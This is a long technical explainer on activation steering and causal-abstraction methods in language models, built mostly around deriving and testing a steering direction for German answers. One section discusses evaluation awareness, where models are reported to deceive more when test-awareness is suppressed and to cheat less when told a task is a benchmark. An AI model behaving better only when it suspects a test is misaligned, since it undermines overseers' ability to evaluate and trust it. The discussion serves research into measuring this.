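The vector for Qwen's last layer had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others, and it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt of the unsteered model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A direction for German could likewise get much of its effect by making the model begin with a typical German first word.

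The vector for the second-to-last layer in Qwen worked through the MLP and directly on the logits, with hardly any change to the attention weights. Adding it only after the attention step preserved over half of its gain. Adding it only to the values of one head restored the full gain, while changing any single head's queries or keys had little effect. In Llama, skipping attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. These results agree with Cheng and colleagues' finding that attention weights play a minor role, although they cover only the one layer that remains after the vector's layer.

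### Comparing several suffixes

For a behaviour such as answering in German, an experimenter could derive directions from several suffixes obtained independently, such as "Answer in German", "Bitte auf Deutsch antworten" and a suffix optimised to produce German text. Akar's 30 suffixes wouldn't work here, because the search matched all of them to the same steering vector. All the directions should come from the same layer and template token, since the reading position can change a direction considerably.

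Their cosine similarities need a benchmark, because a direction computed from a limited number of prompts is partly noise. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed each of its 1,036 concept directions twice, from separate halves of the data, and used the agreement between the halves to estimate the noise. It also compared different concepts across halves, so that noise from shared examples couldn't make them look alike. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the similarities between the two halves for suffixes A and B, a standard correction for noise is

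$$\text{corrected similarity} = \frac{\cos(v_A, v_B)}{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}$$

with $v_A$ and $v_B$ computed from opposite halves. If the two suffixes have a similarity of 0.6 and each agrees with itself at 0.8, the corrected value is 0.75.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) made this kind of comparison for vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors derived with three different prompt cues had similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, while a fourth vector was unrelated to them. The shared direction appeared only in the model where steering changed the behaviour.

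Averaging suffix-derived directions can help isolate a component they share. Suppose each of four directions contains the same component of length 1 and its own unrelated component of length 2, with all these components at right angles to one another. Each direction has a similarity of 0.45 with the shared component. In their average, the unrelated parts shrink to a combined length of 1, and the similarity rises to 0.71. If the shared component causes German answers, the average should work better than the individual directions at the same length, and what remains of each direction after removing the average should work worse. But averaging will also preserve any by-product that all the suffixes share, such as reduced attention to the prompt.

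The next step would be to trace each direction through the later layers and test whether a circuit found with one suffix preserves the effect of the others. Directions for French answers or for answers in capital letters would show how much overlap to expect between different behaviours. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares the attention heads in its circuit with an equal number of random heads from outside it. The same check would be useful here.

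The comparison should include the suffixes themselves, which is possible only because they are text. The experimenter can run the unsteered model with and without each suffix and find the connections that carry the suffix's effect from the template positions to the answer. Freezing all the attention weights at their values from the run without the suffix wouldn't work, because the suffix tokens would then receive no attention. The experimenter could instead freeze only the weights among the other tokens, keeping the suffix's share of attention as it was.

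If the directions and the suffixes all rely on the same connections, and French relies on different ones, the directions probably share a component that the model uses when it follows the instruction. If the directions share connections with one another but not with the suffixes, they share only a way of steering the model. If each suffix relies on its own connections, the model may have several routes to a German answer, and averaging over suffixes would mix them.

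## Which controls must a suffix-derived direction pass?

A control is an additional run that would come out differently if a rival explanation were true. When an added direction makes a model answer in German, there are many rival explanations, and each calls for its own run:

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push this large would do the same |
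| Structured directions of equal length, such as one for French | Any push along a meaningful direction would do the same |
| A range of strengths, including natural scale | The effect needs changes larger than ordinary text produces |
| Ablation with the suffix in the prompt | The suffix works without this component |
| Reversed sign | The effect comes from disturbance, whichever way the state moves |
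| New prompts | The direction only fits the prompts used to derive it |
| Tests of unrelated abilities | The direction changes much more than the language |
| A check for incoherent text | The scoring program counts broken output as German |
| A neutral or scrambled suffix of equal length | The extra text matters, but its meaning doesn't |

Akar's German experiment included neither random directions nor ablation. A study of switching between English, Chinese and Spanish included both.

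### Switching languages along one axis

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, derived directions from ordinary sentences instead of suffixes. For each layer of Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Srivastav collected hidden states from 20,000 translated sentence pairs. Among the 150 directions along which these states varied most, Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages. The steering formula was

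$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction at length 1 and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it. With α = 1, steering therefore moves an English state as far as the average difference between English and Chinese, which makes the natural scale easy to read off. The test prompts came from a different collection of texts.

The results for Qwen at layer 18 of 24 were:

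| Prompt and intervention | Chinese characters in the answer |
|---|---|
| English prompt, no steering | 0% |
| English prompt, steering towards Chinese, α = 5 | 99.4% |
| English prompt, random direction of equal length | 2.7% |
| Chinese prompt, no steering | 89.0% |
| Chinese prompt, steering towards English | 0.1% |
| Chinese prompt, random direction of equal length | 86.6% |

This is good evidence that the effect depends on the steering vector's direction, not just its size. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where random directions applied in the late layers also changed the language of some answers.

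An experimenter needs at least 19 random directions for comparison to meet the usual 5% significance standard. If the derived direction were no different from random ones, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19.

### Why random directions are not enough

Random directions are easy to outperform. Hidden states in these two models contain 2,048 numbers, and in that many dimensions the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.02. A random vector therefore has almost no component along any particular direction the model uses.

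A structured control has the same length as the direction being tested but comes from real data. For a Chinese direction, one candidate is the direction from English to Spanish. If it also produced Chinese answers, both directions might just be moving the model away from English. Such controls matter because, with the function vectors discussed earlier, a vector for the wrong task worked at least as well in Qwen as the intended one.

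Another control keeps the examples but shuffles their labels. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the examples into two groups at random and takes the difference of means as usual. The resulting direction reflects how the examples vary but not the concept. Since two random groups have similar means, the difference is usually short and must be lengthened for a fair comparison.

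An experimenter can also make a control from part of the vector being tested. Popular Rationalism's *The Test That Knows It Is a Test* describes an experiment in which Anthropic split a concept's vector into two components. One lay among patterns that make the model, Claude, more likely to produce particular words later, and the other was the remainder. The researchers rescaled both to the same length before swapping one concept for another. The first component often changed what Claude reported, while the remainder rarely did, even though it had originally been larger. For German, an experimenter could similarly compare the component shared by several suffix directions with the remainder of each direction.

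### Strength and broken text

Experimenters often report only the steering strength that worked best, which hides how narrow the range of strengths that worked was. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mapped that range with 1.4 million answers from three small models, covering 150 target behaviours and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each answer as understeered (the behaviour was missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently).

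As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, it was only 11 to 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. For some behaviours, vectors that had no effect at one strength produced incoherent text at a slightly higher one. Strengths also aren't comparable between methods, since in two of the models, vectors taken from trained classifiers needed a strength (α) about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did.

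One of Srivastav's coherent examples of switching from English to Chinese uses α = 3 at layer 17, which moves the state by three times the average difference between the languages along the axis. This is far closer to natural scale than the function vectors that were 77 and 26 times too long, but it still moves the state further than a typical Chinese sentence would. An experimenter should report the result at α = 1 even if a larger value works better.

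Broken text can also get a high language score. Steering in the last layer of both models often produced repetitive answers, and one Chinese character repeated a hundred times gets a perfect score from a program that counts Chinese characters. Srivastav therefore also measured repetition.

Steering can make an answer false while leaving the text fluent. Given a Chinese prompt about Bob Dylan's 2016 Nobel Prize, the unsteered Qwen model answered in Chinese that Dylan had received the prize. When steered towards English at layer 18, it wrote that he was never awarded it. The answer was fluent English, so neither the language score nor the repetition score would detect the error.

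### Ablation and the supposed English default

Srivastav ablated the axis by setting each state's position along it to the average over both languages, which avoids the overshooting that setting it to zero can cause. In Qwen, ablation in the early and middle layers did not change how much Chinese appeared in answers to Chinese prompts. Ablation in the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%, and the answers shifted strongly towards English. In Llama, it cut the share from 93% to 26%.

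Srivastav concludes that English is the model's default, to which it returns when the signal for Chinese is gone. Another result in the study is hard to reconcile with this. On average, English and Chinese states lie on opposite sides of the overall mean, each half of Δ away from it. Ablation moves a Chinese state to the mean, and steering an English state with α = 0.5 should move it to roughly the same point. But ablation on Chinese prompts led mostly to English, while steering English prompts at that strength in Qwen's last layer produced 98.1% Chinese. If English were the default, both should have produced English.

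One possible reason is that the averages came from United Nations documents and may not describe the model's states while it answers a chat prompt. Another is that information outside the axis also affects the choice of language. Srivastav found some evidence for this, since ablating the axis often failed to remove Spanish.

Ablating the axis at the last layer can show that the logits depend on it, but not that the model uses it earlier to plan an answer in Chinese, because no later layer processes the last layer's output.

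The experimenter should ablate a suffix-derived direction with the suffix still in the prompt, by setting the state's projection onto the direction to its average under a neutral suffix. The control is to shift the state by the same distance in a random direction. If the model stops answering in German only under the ablation, the suffix's effect depended on that component. If the model still answers in German after the ablation, the instruction may have reached the answer tokens directly from the suffix through attention, so the experimenter should repeat the ablation at those tokens too.

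### A direction that could be read but not used for steering

Reversing the sign of a direction should reverse its effect, while damage from a large push should look similar with either sign. *Representation Without Control* applied this test to the realization effect, the finding that human gamblers tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled.

The researchers derived a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was settled or still open. The direction also separated settled from open outcomes in new prompts, including some that another language model had written. They then steered the model on 648 prompts to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

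At a strength of 50, steering towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 francs, and steering towards "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero at every strength tested. The direction evidently contained information about whether the outcome was settled or open, but steering with it did not reliably control the wager.

This null result may have occurred because there was no ordinary effect for steering to reproduce. Unsteered models responded to the wording of the prompts, but not in the way people do, and in Gemma the size of the difference between paired prompts along the direction hardly predicted the difference in wagers (a correlation of 0.07). A suffix is a better starting point because the experimenter can first confirm that the text itself changes the behaviour.

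Scoring also caused problems because the model had to return exactly two whole numbers, and steering sometimes broke this format. At a strength of −50, 106 of the 216 prompts from one source failed, compared with 46 of 216 from another. Dropping invalid answers can change which prompts enter the average, so a German study should count an unreadable answer as a failure.

### Why the average prompt can mislead

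In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that the average effect of steering can hide opposite effects on individual questions. They steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line to the logit difference between the intended answer and its opposite. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, which means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

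The average effect can be positive even when many prompts move the wrong way. If 60% of prompts have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the mean slope is 0.8. A study should therefore report the share of prompts that move the wrong way, as well as the mean effect on prompts not used to derive the direction.

More recent work tries to predict when steering will succeed. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared the distance between two groups of hidden states with the spread inside each group:

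$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\text{variance}_{\text{with}} + \text{variance}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $v$ is the difference of means, and each variance is summed over all the numbers in the hidden state. For the four toy states used earlier, $v$ = (3, 4) has a squared length of 25. The variances are 2 for the English states and 25 for the German ones, so the ratio is 25/27, or 0.93.

Across 38 datasets and six models, this ratio correlated with how well steering worked, at 0.69 to 0.82. In artificial data with a known true direction, it closely tracked how accurately the difference of means recovered that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the estimated direction is poor. But the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so a high ratio can't replace testing the direction with an intervention.

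Fan and colleagues compared hidden states with and without steering over the first few tokens and trained a classifier to predict whether each full answer would be understeered, successful or oversteered. On behaviours left out of training, it scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Early states therefore contain information about the outcome, though the classifier doesn't identify what causes it.

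### Damage to other abilities

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, an evaluation suite that measures the side effects of 23 methods, including ordinary prompting, on two Gemma models. Besides the intended concept, it scores fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics and several kinds of safety-related behaviour. In both models, no form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompting method without also causing more side effects overall.

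The following results are for Gemma-2-2B. The scores for concept, relevance and fluency each run from 0 to 2, and the table gives changes from the unsteered model:

| Method and language of the prompts | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Tailored prompt, other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Fixed instruction, English | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
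| Fixed instruction, other languages | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Difference of means, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Difference of means, other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The difference of means expressed the concept equally well in English and in the other languages, but did more than twice as much damage in the other languages. An experimenter who checked only whether the concept appeared on new prompts would conclude that the direction generalised perfectly. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, so a difference of means might do better at another layer.

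The instructions had side effects too, which suggests judging a suffix-derived direction's side effects against those of the instruction itself. If "Answer in German" lowers a model's mathematics score by 3 points, a direction that also lowers it by 3 points may be reproducing the instruction's effects faithfully, but a 20-point loss would be a problem because the instruction doesn't account for most of it.

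Some weak interventions had the side effect of improving unrelated scores, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that the concepts overlap, because the effect of a general disturbance would not depend on the direction's sign.

### Hiding the signs of a test

AI developers now use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Anthropic's newest models more often expressed a suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of this suspicion than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

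Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looks for unspoken signs of this awareness in a model's hidden states, suppresses them and examines how the model then behaves. Suppressing these signs made Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, behave slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, it increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

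If steering a model away from test awareness makes it deceive more, the model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. But strong steering can also impair a model's judgement, which might itself increase deception. The increase is evidence about test awareness only to the extent that it exceeds the increase from random and structured directions of the same length. Without this comparison, a developer could mistake damage from steering for hidden misbehaviour, or make the opposite mistake.

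The November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts contained internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) finds that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The card therefore provides hardly any effect to compare with that of a random vector.

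The steering experiment in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) shows how easily such experiments can mislead. It took 200 prompts that small models had confidently labelled as tests and steered against a direction for test awareness. On average, 27% of the labels changed to "deployment", with a range of 15.5 to 41% across six models. Because all the prompts were initially labelled as tests, any disturbance could only change labels to "deployment". A vector that made the models answer at random would have changed 50% of them. The main comparison was with rewriting the prompts, which changed 48% of the labels, and it didn't include random vectors. The experiment also measured only how the models labelled the prompts, so it doesn't show that they would act differently.

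The effect of steering can also be compared with the effect of adding text to the prompt. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, began a task that tempts models to cheat with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Repeating the test with a neutral line of the same length would show whether the line's content mattered. A developer with access to the model's hidden states could then derive a direction from the difference in those states and use its length as the natural scale for suppression.

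### Designing a study of German suffixes

A good study would begin with suffixes that separate what the text requests from the language in which it is written:

| | Requests German | Requests English |
|---|---|---|
| **Written in English** | Answer in German | Answer in English |
| **Written in German** | Bitte auf Deutsch antworten | Bitte auf Englisch antworten |

The experimenter first checks that the unsteered model follows all four. Let $h_{EG}$ be the average hidden state for the suffix that is written in English and requests German, and name the others in the same way. The direction for the request is

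$$v_{\text{request}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h_{EG}-h_{EE}) + (h_{GG}-h_{GE})\right]$$

Each subtraction compares two suffixes in the same language, so the effect of having German text in the prompt cancels if it is the same for both requests. A similar calculation isolates that effect and provides a structured control:

$$v_{\text{wording}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h_{GG}-h_{EG}) + (h_{GE}-h_{EE})\right]$$

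Suppose a request for German adds (3, 0) to the hidden state and German wording adds (0, 2). Comparing "Bitte auf Deutsch antworten" with "Answer in English" would give (3, 2), which mixes the two effects. The formulas recover (3, 0) and (0, 2) separately. The experimenter should repeat the comparison with several wordings and pad the four suffixes in each set to the same number of tokens.

The study also needs several optimised suffixes. Each search should start from a different random string and optimise directly for German answers, not for a match to a steering vector. The baseline for each suffix is the same tokens, scrambled into an order that no longer produces German. It is equally long and similarly strange, so subtracting it removes much of the effect that an unreadable string has on the model regardless of language.

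The experimenter uses separate sets of questions for the suffix search, for deriving directions, for choosing the layer and strength, and for the final test, so that the final test doesn't reuse questions from earlier steps. The test questions should have short answers that the model knows in both languages, such as "Which day comes after Monday?" An answer counts as a success only if it is correct and in German. The experimenter writes down the layer, strengths and scoring rules before running the final test.

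On each test question, the experimenter compares the suffix, the derived direction at α = 1 and at several other strengths, and control directions of equal length. These include random directions, the wording direction, a direction for French and one from shuffled labels. Further runs leave the suffix in the prompt and ablate the direction or add it with the sign reversed. The possible explanations lead to different predictions:

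| Test | Sets the language of the answer | Favours German words | Disturbs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | Correct German answers, about as often as with the suffix | A few German words, often the wrong ones | Little change |
| Larger α | Little further gain before the text breaks down | More and more common German words | More errors in any language |
| Banning the first words that the direction promotes most | German answers that begin differently | A return to English | Little difference |
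| Reversed sign, with the German suffix present | Correct English answers | German answers with fewer common words | Errors similar to those without reversal |
| Arithmetic written in digits | Same score as with the suffix | Words intrude among the digits | Lower score |

A direction could do more than one of these things, such as setting the language and favouring a few typical openings. It might also represent German as a topic. Popular Rationalism describes a test in which Anthropic replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while the model continued a Spanish text. Claude kept writing in Spanish, but its answer changed when it was asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the text. The German study should therefore include requests such as "Name a famous writer". If the steered model names Goethe in English, the direction has changed the topic but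 not the language.

### How many prompts and suffixes?

Every intervention uses the same test questions, so the comparison depends on the questions where two interventions differ. Let $b$ be the share on which only the derived direction succeeds, and $c$ the share on which only the control does. The number of questions needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{b+c} + z\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right]^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

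The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% standard, and $z$ depends on how likely the study should be to detect a real difference.

Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting is 15 percentage points, with $b$ = 0.25 and $c$ = 0.10. The formula then gives 160 questions for a 90% chance of detecting it ($z$ = 1.282). With the 30 questions in Akar's main test, the chance would be only about 28%.

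If the direction must outperform five controls, a 10% risk of missing each difference could add up to a 50% risk of missing at least one. Reducing each risk to 2% keeps the total at or below 10%. Then $z$ is 2.054 and the study needs 243 questions, so 250 is a sensible target. The 5% significance threshold needs no adjustment because the direction must outperform every control, not just one.

Asking more questions doesn't make up for testing too few suffixes. If success rates vary between suffixes with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over four suffixes has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many questions the experimenter asks. Sixteen suffixes would reduce this minimum to 2.5 points. Readable and optimised suffixes may behave differently, so an experimenter who wants this precision for both needs sixteen of each.

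## When do interventions add up to an explanation of a mechanism?

A direction for German could outperform every control without showing what the model computes with it. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a complicated system, provides a standard for determining that. The researcher writes down an algorithm and checks whether changing one of its variables affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching part of the network's hidden state. If the effects always match, the algorithm counts as an explanation of what the network does.

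### Swapping a carry

One way to add two-digit numbers is to add the ones digits, set a variable called the carry to 1 if their sum exceeds 9 and to 0 otherwise, and then add the tens digits and the carry. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11 the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one problem, the base, with the value of a variable from another problem, the source. With the carry from 18 + 11, the algorithm's answer to 27 + 64 is 81. The researcher then patches the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the carry from the source run into the base run, and sees whether the network also answers 81. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

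$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with the same answer from both}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

Suppose four swaps give these results:

| Base | Source of the carry | Algorithm after the swap | Network after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 39 | 39 |
| 46 + 38 | 35 + 12 | 74 | 84 |
| 35 + 12 | 18 + 11 | 47 | 47 |

The IIA is 75%. But the last row isn't evidence that the patch works, because both problems have a carry of 0 and a patch with no effect would also give 47. If half of all pairs have the same carry, a patch with no effect scores 50%, so an IIA should be compared with a baseline.

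*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each match as one piece of evidence and notes that the test can be extended to several variables at once. For example, replacing both the carry and the final ones digit with those from 18 + 11 should change an answer of 91 to 89.

### The case for the standard

The test is demanding because many of the required answers are wrong for both prompts. Neither 27 + 64 nor 18 + 11 equals 81, so a patch can't produce 81 by copying the source's answer. Editing the order bit in the puzzle by Shih and colleagues is similarly persuasive because the next state depended on both the edit and the next move.

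*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends the standard on philosophical grounds. On the interventionist view it adopts, explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and making some control possible. An algorithm that passes the test meets all three conditions and also lets a researcher change one variable while leaving the others as they were.

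On one account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for its task, and the state can be wrong. A successful carry patch bears on all three conditions. It puts the value "no carry" into a problem that has a carry, and the network makes exactly the mistake that this value should cause. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) holds that this kind of match between an algorithm's prediction and a network's behavior justifies calling the algorithm a faithful interpretation of the network.

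### When the mapping does the computing

The test depends on a mapping between hidden states and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually look for a linear mapping, in which each variable corresponds to one or more directions, but the theory doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any mapping is allowed, every network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to every algorithm for that task, so a perfect match wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states, that at every layer each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

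The first assumption helps explain the result. If every prompt has its own hidden state, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover both prompts from their states, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output a state that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Such mappings have been found in practice. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as mappings for the name task that Makelov and colleagues had used. They reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia models whose weights were still random, and which therefore couldn't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress.

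Geiger and colleagues see this as a stronger version of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle's argument that, under loose enough rules, almost any physical object runs almost any program. An obvious reply is to tighten the rules by allowing only linear mappings, partly because later layers can easily read linearly stored information.

### Linear mappings can mislead too

A small example shows why linearity isn't enough. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the problem had a carry and −1 if it didn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is the tens digit of the answer, which earlier layers have already worked out. The state is (1, 9) for 27 + 64 and (−1, 2) for 18 + 11. Now define new variables with the linear mapping

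$$z_1 = h_1, \qquad z_2 = h_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}h_1$$

The two states become (1, 8.5) and (−1, 2.5). Taking $z_1$ from the source gives (−1, 8.5), and reversing the mapping gives the hidden state (−1, 8). The network then outputs 81, as the algorithm requires. The opposite swap gives 39, which is also correct.

The IIA is 100%, although the later layers don't use the carry. The rule that a carry adds one to the tens digit comes from the mapping. Checking for unnatural states wouldn't help either, because (−1, 8) is the ordinary state for 50 + 31.

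In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the term "parasite feature" for such a combination of a direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated direction that changes the output. They proved that a linear mapping can always join two such directions if the input groups are separate and compact enough compared with the push needed to change the output. Under stricter conditions, a similar theorem covers rotations, the more restricted mappings that distributed alignment search normally uses.

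They also found a parasite feature for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Rotations failed to locate a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible mapping, which also stretched and skewed two dimensions, succeeded on problems left out of its training. When they moved the hidden state within those two dimensions, problems with and without a carry separated along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one.

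Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition. It might have compensated for the loss, but together the two results are good evidence against this particular carry variable. In Pythia-1B, the same kind of mapping made verbs follow an invented rule, with "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman".

### Testing on new inputs

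Another reply to the theorem is that a mapping has to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. In the name task, a flexible mapping trained on one set of names did badly on a different set. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the mapping is contrived, because the mapping still gives control. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by first judging whether each pair matches, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces.

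Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their five tasks, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits, and a changed version gives the prices in lira instead of dollars. For each new prompt, they patched the state of a key variable into several prompts that the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the algorithm required. If they did, the researchers predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly. On average, this method's AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods, which included the model's confidence and probes trained without regard to what the model uses.

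A false explanation can still work on new inputs. The mapping in the two-number example works for every addition problem, and the one in Llama worked on new problems of the same kind. Predicting the network's errors is a harder test. If the network in the example gets a tens digit wrong, the unused record of the carry may still be correct, so that record would predict errors poorly.

### How many explanations fit?

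In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this as "either one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

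The researchers tested just two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of what its units compute.

The ambiguity grew with network size: the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models learn far more tasks than that, which may reduce the ambiguity, but they are much too large for anyone to count every perfect mapping.

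Some researchers may not mind having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction, control or decisions. They read part of Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov's group as a pragmatic defence of distributed alignment search, on the grounds that its results still predict and control behaviour. Huang and colleagues similarly present predicting errors as a way to make models safer and more reliable.

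This is a sensible standard for an engineer, but an explanation can be "useful" in very different ways. The parasite feature for the carry gives good control over Llama's answers but reveals almost nothing about how Llama adds. An explanation that predicts when the unmodified model will fail deserves more trust, even if another explanation would predict the same failures.

### What exactly does a score measure?

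An IIA is an estimate from a limited number of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the quantity behind it as an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; i \sim \Pi}\left[\,Y(x,i)\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts, $\Pi$ is the distribution of swaps, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the network and the algorithm agree.

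Researchers often look at results while an experiment is running and stop once the score is good enough, which inflates the score. Suppose the true agreement is 50%, and the researcher hopes for at least 75%. The chance of seeing that after eight swaps is 14%. If the researcher also looks after four swaps and stops there if the score is at least 75%, the chance rises to 34%.

Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After 2,000 tests, its margin is 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for a similar interval that allows the results to be checked only once. In a more refined version, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of θ, and a value is discarded once the gambler's money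 has grown twentyfold. This version used the data much more efficiently, with a margin of about half a percentage point in tests on GPT-2 Small.

One experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits and simplified versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The agreement between the original and the simplified network depended heavily on how many of those units each test swapped:

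| Method of simplifying | Each unit swapped with 10% chance | Each unit swapped with 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with fitted formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With the milder swaps, 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement for the first method. With the harsher swaps, no simplified network met that threshold. A certificate therefore applies only to the kind of swap the researcher specified.

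For the name task in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee copied the outputs of selected attention heads from normal prompts into corrupted ones. Copying thirteen heads restored 97.2% of the preference for the right name, and copying three restored 96.4%. The method certified that both figures were above 95%, so a high certified score evidently doesn't identify a single circuit. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen score but can't show that the score captures the mechanism. The method could also certify the parasite feature for the carry.

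### What a direction for German would need

*Parasite Features* describes a feature by both the value it takes for each input and the effect of that value on the output. Steering with a suffix-derived direction tests only the effect. A single direction also leaves out the other variables in the computation and the rule that combines them.

A small algorithm could supply all of these. It has one variable for the language of the answer and another for its meaning, and its rule is to output the word for that meaning in that language. Take the base prompt "Which day comes after Monday? Answer in German" and the source prompt "What is three plus four, in words? Answer in French". The algorithm makes four predictions:

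| Taken from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Dienstag |
| Language | mardi |
| Meaning | sieben |
| Both | sept |

The answers "mardi" and "sieben" are the most informative, because neither prompt produces them on its own. A third variable for capital letters would allow further combinations, such as "MARDI".

The language variable here usually needs two dimensions rather than a single direction, because the average states for English, German and French usually form a triangle. An experimenter could find these dimensions by averaging over many questions with a suffix for each language, and find the dimensions for meaning by averaging over languages for each answer. The next step would be to swap only the part of the state in the relevant dimensions, at several layers, since the model may determine the language before it determines the answer.

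Using averages leaves much less freedom than searching for any mapping that gives the right outputs. Averages can still combine a trace of the suffix that the model doesn't use with an unrelated push towards German, so the experimenter would also have to ablate the language dimensions while the suffix is present. The prompts for the swaps should use new questions and new wordings of the instruction, and the two languages should always differ so that a patch with no effect never counts as a success.

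The method of Huang and colleagues suggests one more test. Models sometimes answer in English despite an instruction to answer in German. If the language variable is real, its value on those prompts should already be English before the answer begins. Patching that value into a prompt where the German suffix normally works should then produce an English answer.
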